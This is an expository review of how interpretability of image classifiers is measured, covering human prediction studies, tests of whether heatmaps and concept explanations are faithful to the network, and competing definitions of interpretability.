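People might do better with a rule than with a heatmap. *AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) explains a vision transformer's decision about one class with a scorecard. The method sorts regions of the photograph into coloured groups, such as wheels or windows. A group earns points if it covers enough of the photograph, and the answer is "yes" if the total reaches a threshold. On the school-bus card, three groups can earn 4 points each, three can earn 2 each, and the threshold is 5.

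The cards are short. Across 20 randomly chosen classes, they matched the transformer's decisions 98.4% of the time, with "yes" and "no" decisions weighted equally. Thirty people studied three cards, each with six solved examples, and predicted the transformer's answer for 24 new photographs. They did not know which object each card was for. Their predictions matched the transformer's answers 60.4% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and perfect use of the cards would give 87.5%.

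The arithmetic is simple, so the hard part was probably recognising the groups in a new photograph and judging their size. The test was also harder than ordinary use because Tredowicz and colleagues included many look-alikes, such as objects that resemble a school bus. They did not test anyone without a card, so the study does not show how much the cards helped.

Three photographs were especially informative because the card gave "yes" and the transformer gave "no". Participants answered "yes" for these 70% of the time. They may have been following the card, although they also tended to answer "yes" for other photographs.

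### Predicting what activates a unit

Some experiments test whether people can predict a network's final answer. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) were the first to test whether people can predict what happens inside a network, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They used a forced-choice task, in which people must choose one of two options.

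In the standard version, one side of the screen shows a participant nine images that strongly activate a channel of InceptionV1, and the other side shows nine that activate it weakly. Between them are two new photographs, one that activates the channel strongly and one that activates it weakly. The participant has to pick the one that activates it strongly. If the nine strongly activating images all show floppy ears, for example, the participant would pick a photograph of a spaniel.

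The strongly activating images were either real photographs or pictures made by feature visualisation, which adjusts an image until a unit responds strongly. In the first experiment, ten people were right 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with the artificial pictures. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. Without any images to learn from, they were right close to 50% of the time.

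Borowski and colleagues included the photographs only as a simple baseline and were surprised by how well they worked. In this task, at least, artificial pictures did not have the advantage over photographs that supporters of feature visualisation had expected.

A second experiment with 23 people compared specialists, who knew about convolutional networks or feature visualisation, with lay people. The two groups did not differ significantly. With so few participants, a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed, but the task clearly does not require training in machine learning. Borowski and colleagues also write that they were often surprised when participants chose the right photograph, and could not explain how the participants had done it.

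*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the task to 767 units in nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to a version of ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. When the examples were photographs, participants scored around 80% for every network. Units were no easier to understand in larger networks or in those trained on more data, and scores were slightly lower for the newest designs than for InceptionV1.

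The test photographs behind the 80% score came from the extreme ends of each unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with slightly less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Scores fell sharply when the examples were real photographs, and almost to chance when they were artificial. People had apparently learned what a unit's strongest images have in common, which is only a small part of how the unit behaves.

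### Units compared with directions

Single units may be the wrong thing to test. If a layer encodes more patterns than it has units, the images that activate a unit most strongly will be a mixture, and people will have trouble finding what they share. Colin and colleagues tested this in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, which also measured how far directions are from single units. They recruited 481 people and analysed the answers of the 392 who passed their checks.

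The researchers chose 80 units in ResNet-50 and 80 in VGG16, and paired each unit with a direction. To find the direction, they took the 300 images that activated the unit most, used CRAFT to split the layer's activations for those images into ten directions, and chose the one that was most often the strongest. Each participant did 40 forced-choice trials, either all with units or all with directions.

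The first experiment repeated the original task on ResNet-50. People scored 78.8% with units, close to the 83.0% that Zimmermann and colleagues had found, and 83.5% with directions. But Colin and colleagues noticed that some trials had a shortcut. In one, the weakly activating images showed monkeys, and so did one of the two test photographs, so a participant could pick the other photograph without knowing what the unit responds to.

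They therefore repeated the experiment with a semantic control. For each set of strongly activating images, they looked for weakly activating images from the same ImageNet categories, or from broader categories if there were too few. If the strong images show dogs, the weak ones should too, so people can no longer tell them apart by the kind of object alone.

| Experiment | Participants | Units | Directions |
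|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original task | 133 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, with control | 130 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, with control | 129 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Directions were significantly easier in all three experiments. In ResNet-50 the gap grew from 4.7 to 8.9 points with the control. If people had done better with directions only because of the shortcut, the gap should have shrunk.

The control only partly worked. Colin and colleagues looked through the trials and still found some that people could solve by recognising the kind of object. They also tested one direction per unit, learned from that unit's strongest images. This makes the comparison of pairs fair, but directions learned from a whole layer at once might be easier or harder to understand.

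In both networks, people did better with directions from deeper layers (the correlations with depth were 0.35 and 0.38), but units showed no significant trend with depth. This makes sense if deep layers contain recognisable patterns, such as parts of animals, but spread each one over many units.

The choice of variables also changed how the networks compared. VGG16 and ResNet-50 scored almost the same with units (77.1% and 76.2%), but ResNet-50 did significantly better with directions (85.1% against 81.5%). Colin and colleagues attribute this to the difference in axis alignment described earlier (0.40 against 0.45). They reason that if ResNet-50 mixes more patterns in each unit, testing single units makes it look harder to understand than it is. This is reasonable, but a comparison of two networks can't rule out other explanations. Whatever the explanation, a claim that one network is more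 interpretable than another should specify which variables people were looking at.

### How people can answer by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much the shortcut contributes to forced-choice scores. They took trials from Zimmermann and colleagues' study and replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the unit's activation range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. The replacement images carry almost no information about what the unit responds to, so people should have scored 50%.

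Participants scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 (62 people) and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (46 people), both significantly above chance. The weakly activating images were still on the screen, and participants could use them to rule out one of the two test photographs. In one example, it is easy to see that a unit does not detect corn, but hard to say what it does detect.

Shortcuts like this inflate scores more for some networks than for others. Zimmermann and colleagues had found scores of 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. But ResNet-50 is 23 points above its own baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its own, which reverses the ranking.

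Subtraction is not the only way to correct for a baseline, however. ResNet-50 could have gained at most 40 points over its baseline, and ViT-B/32 at most 46.4. A common correction divides the gain by the largest possible gain:

corrected score = (score − baseline) / (100 − baseline).

This gives 23/40 = 0.575 for ResNet-50 and 26.4/46.4 = 0.569 for ViT-B/32, so the two are practically tied. The control experiment is therefore good evidence against the old ranking but only weak evidence for the opposite one.

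The comparison of units with directions did not include such a baseline, so its scores are probably somewhat inflated too. Elimination is unlikely to explain the advantage of directions, because the gap was wider under the semantic control. The smaller difference between ResNet-50 and VGG16 is less certain.

### Pointing and describing

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* proposes two tasks that would avoid the problem because they have no wrong option to rule out. Both use directions that a sparse autoencoder finds in the network's last layer. Participants learn about a direction from an artificial picture, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heatmaps showing where it is active in those photographs.

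The localizability task tests whether people can tell where a direction is active. The participant clicks on a new photograph, and the researchers look up the clicked point on a heatmap that the participant can't see. The heatmap comes from RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records the effect. Let *p* be the share of the heatmap's pixels with values no higher than the clicked one, and *m* the same share for the heatmap's mean value. The score is

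*s* = 0.5 × *p*/*m* if *p* is below *m*, and otherwise *s* = 0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*).

Suppose a direction is active only around a dog's ear, so that 80% of the pixels have values below the mean and *m* is 0.8. A click near the ear with *p* = 0.9 scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1/0.2 = 0.75. A click on the grass with *p* = 0.4 scores 0.25.

A score of 0.5 is what a click on a point of average value earns, although Colin and colleagues describe it as chance. Someone who clicked at random on this heatmap would average 0.35, because most of the picture is below the mean. If *m* were 0.5, random clicks would average 0.5. Random clicking therefore scores slightly better on directions that are active over large areas.

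The semanticity task tests whether people can say what a direction responds to. Participants write a short description and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers then calculate two scores automatically. The first is plausibility, for which CLIP, the network that matches images with text, compares the description with small pieces of the nine photographs. It ranged from about 0.13 to 0.35, compared with an expected average of 0.19 for descriptions of unrelated directions. The second is agreement, for which a language model measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same direction are.

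The main study used six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were trained to classify labelled images. The other four are foundation models, which are trained on very large image collections and have many uses. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images with text. For one photograph from each of 559 broad categories, the researchers tested the three directions that mattered most for the label. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

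| Network | Localizability (× 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models did worse than the similarly sized ViT-B on localizability, plausibility and agreement. Networks whose directions are active in small, compact areas tended to do better on all three. This makes sense, since an ear is easier to point to and name than something spread across half a photograph.

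The size of the difference depends on the scoring method. When the researchers scored the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. ViT-S fell from second place to fourth. A heatmap is itself an explanation that may be inaccurate, so a person could click on the right place and still lose points.

Plausibility has a similar weakness because its score depends on what CLIP can recognise. A precise description of an unusual texture could score lower than a vague one that CLIP matches easily. CLIP is also one of the six networks in the comparison. However, the broad result does not depend on one scorer. When the researchers repeated the scoring with six other image-and-text models, ViT-B always came first and SigLIP last among the five larger networks.

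Measuring agreement does not require a judge of this kind, but people can agree on something uninformative. They would agree perfectly if everyone wrote "dog" for every direction. To address this, Elisha and colleagues collected descriptions of one or two words in their study of ConEx, which combines concepts with heatmaps. They checked whether people described the same concept similarly and different concepts from the same class differently.

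Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is unrelated to how well a network performs, but their study could have missed a real trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. The correlations between the three interpretability measures and ImageNet accuracy ranged from −0.48 to −0.60. With only six networks, a correlation needs a magnitude above roughly 0.8 to be statistically significant.

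The main study did not include any convolutional networks, so its ranking is not evidence about ResNet-50 or ConvNeXt. The tasks would be easy to use with such networks, because they need only a direction and some images. A convolutional network's late layers also keep the grid of positions that the clicking task depends on.

A test can also combine describing and pointing. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, participants first described what a unit responds to, then marked how strongly it would respond in 16 parts of each of ten images. Half of the images were strong examples and half were random, so people also had to recognise when the unit would not respond. But the researchers removed participants whose descriptions of both of their units were missing or very unspecific. Some were probably careless, but others may have tried and failed to understand the units, and leaving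 them out would make the units look easier to understand than they are.

### Confidence and accuracy

In the comparison of six transformers, people were most confident about DINOv2 (3.68 on average), but it came last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. A researcher who measured only confidence would have picked it as the easiest network to understand.

The scorecard experiment gave a similar result for individuals. Participants who felt surer of their answers did not match the transformer significantly more often (a correlation of 0.07), and neither did those who found the rule easier to work out (0.24). With 30 people, the experiment could have missed a weak relationship, but confidence was not a good predictor of who had understood the rule.

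Confidence ratings can be more informative when people give one for each answer. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, people rated how sure they were after every answer, on a four-point scale. Their ratings averaged 2.95 when they had identified the bird correctly and 2.32 when they had not. But these answers were about the bird's true species, so the ratings may partly reflect how easy the bird was to recognise.

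People also value explanations that do not help them much. Kim and colleagues asked HIVE participants how accurate a network without explanations would have to be for them to choose it over one with explanations. On average, they wanted 6.2 percentage points more accuracy for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more for high-risk uses, such as self-driving cars. Some of these participants had done the agreement task, where people accepted more than half of the wrong predictions they saw.

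## Whether an explanation people understand is true of the network

A person can find an explanation clear, feel sure of it and still be wrong about the network, because the explanation itself may be wrong. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the network computes. It can vary independently of how well people understand the explanation, as four accounts of the toy network's husky score show:

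| | True of the network | False of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Clear to the breeder | "The evidence for husky was at the top left" | "The bottom half made no difference" |
| Obscure to the breeder | The table of activations and weights | The same table with a weight of +1 for channel 2 |

(A weight of +1 would give a score of 4 instead of 2.)

### What the toy heatmap hides

The breeder would probably draw both clear conclusions from the same Grad-CAM map. The score of 2 is the sum of +3 at the top left and −1/2 in each bottom cell, but Grad-CAM removes the negative values, so she sees only the 3.

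Deleting cells reveals the mistake. Setting the top-left activations to zero lowers the score from 2 to −1 and the husky probability from 0.88 to 0.27. Setting the two bottom cells to zero instead raises the score to 3 and the probability to 0.95. The map doesn't show that the bottom cells lower the score, because they look exactly like the top-right cell, which has no effect.

The map correctly shows the evidence in favour of "husky", but it is wrong about half the picture if readers take it to show what affected the score. A second colour for negative values or a caption could prevent this misunderstanding.

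### Deleting and inserting pixels

A real network's behaviour can't be listed in a short table to check a heatmap against, and people can't tell by eye whether the heatmap is faithful to the network. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a network that recognises a car partly by the road. A heatmap that highlights the road would be right, but it would score badly if it were judged by how well it covers the car.

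They propose two tests that do not rely on human judgement. Deletion removes the pixels in order of importance according to the map and records the class probability along the way. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order. In both cases the score is essentially the average probability,

score = (1/*n*) Σₖ *p*(picture at step *k*),

where *n* is the number of steps. A good map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

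Deleting the toy network's cells in the order top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right gives husky probabilities of 0.88 (at the start), 0.27, 0.27, 0.38 and 0.50. The score is their average, 0.46, and lower is better. A bad map that ranked the bottom cells first and the top left last would score 0.84. The Grad-CAM map gives three cells a value of zero, so their order is open, but even the worst order scores only 0.51. The test therefore separates a good map from a bad one, but it barely penalises a map for leaving out negative evidence.

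Altering real photographs can produce pictures unlike anything in the network's training data. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval patch restored on a plain background might look like a balloon to the classifier, so they start insertion from a blurred photograph. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in small blurred areas from their surroundings. The probability can still change because the picture is strange rather than because evidence was removed.

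The deletion and insertion tests can also contradict each other. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) compared heatmap methods on ResNet-50 and ImageNet. Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score (0.065) but the worst insertion score (0.154), while Grad-CAM scored 0.139 on deletion and 0.563 on insertion. This is probably because removing the scattered pixels that Integrated Gradients highlights disrupts the network, but restoring them does not produce a recognisable object.

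Several researchers have tried to make the altered pictures less strange. In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) shift every pixel very slightly in a direction that should change the network's label. They then undo the shifts, starting with the pixels the attribution map ranks highest, and record how the probability of the original label recovers. SmoothGrad performed best of 16 methods. Because the test uses gradients to find the shifts, it may favour maps made from gradients.

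The choice of test matters because the maps differ so much. Nieradzik and colleagues found an average correlation between methods of 0.48 on ResNet-50 and only 0.22 on a small ConvNeXt. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that tests using common ways of removing pixels often cannot reliably distinguish valid maps from random ones, and proposes replacing the removed pixels with realistic content. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) matches the training images to the altered test images, so that the network has already seen images with missing regions.

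### A high score by another route

A map can score well on the insertion test without reflecting how the network classified the original photograph. Zhang and McMillan showed this by optimising a map for the test. Their map scored 0.849 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.563 for Grad-CAM.

They then checked which channels produced that score. For each photograph, they switched off channels in the last convolutional block one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss lowered the class probability most, until the probability had fallen by half. They repeated the insertion test with those channels off and calculated

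*ρ* = insertion score with the channels off / insertion score with all channels on.

When the channels essential for the original photograph were switched off, Grad-CAM kept 43% of its score and the optimised map kept 82%, so most of the optimised map's score came from other channels. Switching off the same number of random channels made almost no difference to any method. When the researchers ran their optimisation on a completely black image, ResNet-50 still predicted the target class in 97.1% of cases.

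Nobody would choose such a map to explain a photograph, and the established methods in the comparison kept only 38% to 46% of their scores. The experiment is therefore better evidence against trusting the insertion test alone than against ordinary heatmaps. The check on channels also has a weakness, because switching channels off can create activations as unnatural as a photograph with parts missing.

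### Randomisation tests

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that if a heatmap explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses what it has learned. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, from the last layer back to the first. In another, they trained a second network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its heatmaps with those of the network trained on the correct labels.

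Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Guided backpropagation calculates the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. Selvaraju and colleagues had combined it with Grad-CAM to bring out the tiger cat's stripes, and that combination also failed this test. The stripes may therefore have appeared in the explanation because they were in the photograph, whether or not the network used them.

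Adebayo and colleagues found that saliency maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines and has no access to the classifier. An outline of a bird looks like a sensible reason for the label "bird", so a map can be easy to understand even when it misrepresents how the network reached its answer.

After the researchers randomised several layers of the network, the Integrated Gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, but its positive and negative values were scrambled. Its correlation with the original map fell to about zero when the researchers kept the signs of the values, but stayed high when they ignored the signs.

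These tests became popular, but researchers later found faults in them. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out that maps of random noise would pass with an excellent score, since two such maps have nothing in common. The tests therefore unfairly favor noisy gradient maps.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its features when only the later layers are randomised. Suppose the toy network's class weights change from 3 and −1 to 1 and 2. The Grad-CAM map changes a lot, with a value of 1 at the top left and in both bottom cells. But the top right is still 0, and would be for any weights, because neither channel is active there. This similarity lowers the map's score on the randomisation test, even though the 0 is correct. In Binder and colleagues' occlusion tests, guided backpropagation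 clearly outperformed plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of the randomisation result.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, offer two repairs. One averages the maps over 50 noisy copies of each photograph before comparing them, which removes much of the advantage of noise. The other randomises the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

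change = (disorder after − disorder before) / disorder before,

where disorder is the entropy of the map's values, which is higher when the values are more evenly spread. Among ten methods, none was consistently best across the four combinations of network and images, and Hedström and colleagues conclude that all of them fall short in absolute terms.

Recent results still conflict. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of a crop disease classifier, repeated the original test on 40 photographs. When the final classifier's weights were randomized, the correlation between the maps before and after was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's maps changed substantially only when earlier layers were randomized too, so SmoothGrad, which did best in Nieradzik and colleagues' comparison, partly failed this test.

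*Playing the network backward* (2026) found that fully randomising a VGG-16 changed how LIME's maps ranked pixels but left their outlines nearly the same (a correlation of about 0.86). LIME scores whole regions of a photograph, and the shapes of those regions come from the photograph. A person who judged the maps by their shapes could easily miss the change.

Some applied researchers now combine several checks. *AgroVisNet* (2026), another study of plant diseases, ran deletion and insertion tests on 200 images, compared the results with a random control and randomised the later layers. Combining checks is sensible, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that a method can pass both randomisation tests and still be uninformative for the task.

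### Manipulated pictures of units

Pictures of what a unit responds to can also be false. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos and colleagues added a few units to InceptionV1 that detect whether the input is a photograph or an artificial picture made by feature visualisation. With this change, a unit can respond to photographs as before but copy a different unit when the picture is artificial. A unit that responds to feathers in photographs can therefore have a visualisation that shows a doughnut.

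Altering the visualisation of every unit in the last layer of one network only reduced its accuracy on ImageNet from 69.146% to 68.744%. In a ResNet-50, a different technique made the visualisations of all 512 units in one layer nearly identical, with no change in accuracy.

Visualisations might mislead even when nobody has tampered with the network, which would matter more. Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations caused by a visualisation of a class with those caused by photographs of the same class. In the first two thirds of an ordinary InceptionV1, the two differed about as much as activations from photographs of unrelated classes. They became more similar only in the last third.

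A visualisation shows what activates a unit most, which reveals little about how the unit responds to other images. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, without strong assumptions about the unit, knowing its extremes does not guarantee that someone can predict whether a new image will bring its activation closer to the maximum or the minimum.

The proof rules out a guarantee, but the pictures may still be useful in practice. In the forced-choice experiments, artificial pictures helped people with photographs from the extremes of a unit's activation range but hardly helped with less extreme ones, as one would expect if the pictures are accurate only near the unit's maximum activation.

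Later work has made the manipulation easier to hide. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) does this without adding units, and *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) also changes which real photographs activate a unit most. Comparing visualisations with photographs is still a good way to catch honest mistakes, but an auditor cannot rely on it when a developer wants to mislead them.

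### Measuring both qualities

A few researchers have measured both faithfulness and comprehension for the same kind of explanation. In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) factorise a layer's activations into concepts, much as CRAFT does, and then rebuild the activations from those concepts. They run the rest of the network on the rebuilt activations and compare the result with the original output. If rebuilding changed the toy network's channel averages from 1 and 1 to 0.9 and 1, the husky score would be 1.7 instead of 2, a relative error of 15%.

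Researchers compared non-negative factorisation with two other ways of finding concepts, clustering and principal component analysis (PCA). Clustering assigns each piece of an image to a single group. PCA finds the directions that capture the most variation and allows negative values, so one direction can stand for one pattern minus another. PCA was the most faithful to the network, factorisation was nearly as faithful, and clustering was the least faithful.

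In an experiment, 157 people saw a highlighted concept in a photograph and matched it to one of five sets of examples. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Network and images | Factorisation | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

PCA, the most faithful method, was the hardest to understand in all three settings. Factorisation was both more faithful and easier to understand than clustering, so the two qualities do not always conflict, although its advantage in the matching task was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. Participants did not always notice that PCA was harder to understand. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, their average confidence was 78.3% for PCA and 77.7% for factorisation.

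Zhang and colleagues also suggest using the rebuilt version as the classifier, which makes the explanation exact. This lowers accuracy by 2% to 5% with 30 or more concepts per class. But participants saw concepts from sets of 10, so the experiment does not show that people would understand the larger sets.

HU-MCD tries to make concepts recognisable while accounting for the whole class score. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, use a segmentation program to cut photographs into meaningful pieces, and group the pieces by their activations in a ResNet-50. Each group defines a concept, which can cover several directions. The method then splits a photograph's activations into a part *φ*ⱼ for each concept and a remainder that no concept covers. Apart from a constant, the class score is

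*S*꜀ = Σⱼ *w* · *φ*ⱼ + *w* · *φ*(remainder),

where *w* holds the class weights. In the toy network, the mixture *u* described earlier contributed +2.52 and *v* contributed −0.52. If the breeder recognised *u* as fur and could make nothing of *v*, the explanation would be "+2.52 for fur, −0.52 for something unidentified". Unlike the Grad-CAM map, it would include the negative evidence and show her how much remained unexplained.

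In a study with 41 people, HU-MCD did much better than ACE and MCD, the method it builds on:

| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the highlighted concept | 70.24% | 42.93% | 31.22% |
| Concepts judged recognisable | 67.12% | 45.66% | 50.34% |

Participants could select up to three of the five candidates, so the matching scores are not directly comparable with those in the previous experiment.

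To test faithfulness, Grobrügge and colleagues deleted and inserted whole concepts in 500 photographs. HU-MCD did better than ACE and at least as well as MCD. When HU-MCD processes a piece of a photograph, it makes the network ignore the hidden area in each layer instead of painting it grey. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* reports in its supplement that grey filling gave worse results, which supports the concern about unnatural pictures.

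The supplement also gives a completeness score for each class, which measures how much of the class weights the concepts account for. The scores ranged from 0.65 for airliners to 0.79 for police vans, so a substantial part of the weights remained unexplained. The exact sum guarantees that the explanation omits nothing from the total. But it follows from the algebra and would hold even for meaningless directions, so it does not guarantee that "fur" is the right name for *u*. The method works only in a layer where all later steps are linear, so it does not explain how the earlier layers produced the activations.

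### Does faithfulness belong in the definition?

The argument for including faithfulness in the definition of interpretability has three premises:

1. A network is interpretable to the degree that people can understand how it works or why it gave an output.
2. People understand something only if what they believe about it is largely true.
3. An unfaithful explanation gives people false beliefs about the network.

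It follows that an unfaithful explanation does not make a network more interpretable, however clear it is.

This report uses the definition in the first premise, but not everyone shares it. A false but clear explanation might satisfy Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, which requires only understandable terms. It would not satisfy Miller's, because someone who wrongly believes the bottom half of the toy photograph made no difference has not understood the cause of the decision.

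The claim that understanding requires truth fits ordinary usage. A person who thinks the feather unit detects doughnuts misunderstands the unit, however confident they are. Geirhos and colleagues make the related argument that a visualisation provides no meaningful understanding of a unit unless it helps people predict the unit's response. But if every detail had to be true, nobody could understand a large network, since every usable explanation simplifies. Calling a unit a "curve detector", for example, idealises it slightly but is still very useful. The claim is therefore plausible only if it requires explanations to be largely true, in the sense of accurate enough for the person's purpose, which makes faithfulness a matter of degree.

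Unfaithful explanations don't always give people false beliefs. An engineer who knows that Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero won't conclude that those cells had no effect, but a dog breeder who doesn't know this may. A false explanation can also help people predict the network's labels correctly for a while. If a network responds to any white background, the explanation "it looks for snow" will work until someone photographs a dog against a white wall. This is a reason to test faithfulness separately, since a person's success at predicting labels may depend on which photographs the experimenter chose.

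Zhang and colleagues, who developed the invertible explanations, take the opposing view and treat interpretability and fidelity as two requirements. The concepts must mean something to people, and the explanation must lead to the same predictions as the network. Their results support keeping the two separate, because a single combined score would have hidden that the PCA concepts needed to be clearer and the clusters more accurate.

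Much of the disagreement comes from applying the word "interpretable" to different things. Zhang and colleagues apply it to the concepts in an explanation, which can be clear even if the network never uses them. In the argument for including faithfulness, the word applies to the network. If interpretability means that people can understand the network, that argument seems right, provided that how accurate an explanation must be depends on its purpose. Researchers can accept this and still report comprehension and faithfulness separately, because a high score on one cannot make up for failure on the other.

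## Whether these dimensions together define interpretability

An explanation can be true of the network and still mean nothing to the person reading it. Whether people understand it seems to depend on its terms, grain and coverage, and on who they are. Combined into one definition, these dimensions would read:

*A network is interpretable to an audience to the degree that it has an explanation in terms the audience recognises, at a grain that suits the audience and its purpose, covering the behaviour the purpose concerns.*

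No published definition seems to combine exactly these conditions, but each has advocates, such as Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues for terms, Prabhakaran and colleagues for the choice of unit, and Tomsett and colleagues for the audience. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, the later version of their roadmap, list something close to all four: what the basic units of an explanation are, how many it contains, whether it is local or global, and how experienced the user is. But they offer these as hypotheses about what makes tasks or methods alike, and their list also includes time pressure, how the units combine, and how well people understand uncertainty.

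### Lists of dimensions in surveys

*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods by intent, object, presentation and methodology. "Intent" is whether a method explains a trained network (passive) or builds a network to be explainable (active), not the user's purpose. "Object" is how much the explanation covers, from a single image to the whole model. "Presentation" is the form of the explanation, such as a heatmap, a concept or an example image. "Methodology" is whether the method gets its evidence from associations, by intervening on the model, or by trying alternative inputs.

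In their survey of neural network interpretability, Zhang and colleagues also use the dimensions passive versus active and local versus global. Their third dimension is the type of explanation, which they rank by increasing explanatory power: examples, attribution, the meaning of hidden units, and logical rules. They reason that a rule is explicit, whereas someone looking at a heatmap has to complete the explanation themselves ("it focused on this part").

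This ranking is a poor guide to what people understand. Example photographs worked very well in Borowski and colleagues' experiment, while people who used Tredowicz and colleagues' short scorecards did little better than guessing. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but an explicit rule can be hard to use.

*FICNN* (Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas, 2023) proposes six factors for convolutional networks. The factors cover only methods that show what a network has learned, not explanations of single predictions. Two come close to addressing human comprehension. Feedback semanticity is whether a method's result corresponds to a concept that means something to people, and feedback modality is the form the result takes, such as a number, a heatmap or a synthetic image.

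| List | Bears on what people understand | Mainly sorts methods |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Object, presentation | Intent, methodology |
| Zhang and colleagues | Type of explanation, local to global | Passive or active |
| Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas | Feedback semanticity, feedback modality | When the method is added, whether it is class-specific, labels it needs, how much of the architecture it covers |

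The division is not perfectly sharp. For example, whether a method is class-specific affects its coverage. But none of the three lists includes the audience, even though Wan and colleagues describe theirs as human-centred. This omission makes sense for a catalogue, because a method's place in it should not depend on who is reading. It also means that none of the lists could define interpretability without major additions.

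### A formal definition with four conditions

The closest thing to a joint definition comes from Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*. They hypothesise that a model is interpretable to a given user if it meets four conditions:

- The user can correctly predict the model's outputs.
- The model keeps only the information that the task requires, and ignores details such as the brightness of a single pixel.
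- The model's variables mean the same as the user's words, so that "red" in the model is what the user calls red.
- The model computes its answer in a way the user can reason about.

The prediction condition has a simple form. Let *f* be the model, *h* the user's mental model of it, and *τ* a translation into the user's terms. Then

*τ*(*f*(*x*)) = *h*(*τ*(*x*)) for every input *x*.

The breeder could translate a photograph into "pointed ears, no snow" and predict "husky" from that description, or she could run the network and read its label. The condition holds if both methods always give the same answer.

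Nobody could check this for every image. Black-and-white images of just 10 by 10 pixels come in 2¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 10³⁰. (Barbiero and colleagues say this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, but that number is about 10⁸⁰, and exceeding it would take images of 17 by 17 pixels.) If the model used only ten yes-or-no concepts, a person could check all 1,024 cases. This is the main reason for the condition about discarding information.

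The condition about reasoning depends most clearly on the user. Suppose a score is high when a photograph shows a harness or snow, but low when it shows both or neither. Write *x*₁ and *x*₂ for the two properties, each 0 or 1, and let the score be *β* when they are equal and *α* + *β* when they differ. A student who can only add up weighted evidence has to use *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*. In any such sum, the scores for "both" and "neither" add up to the same total as the scores for "harness only" and "snow only". The real totals are 2*β* and 2*α* + 2*β*, so no choice of weights works unless *α* is zero. A researcher who can also handle a correction for "both" gets it right with

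*αx*₁ + *αx*₂ − 2*α* max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) + *β*.

The same two-input model is therefore interpretable to the researcher and not to the student, although both know perfectly well what snow is.

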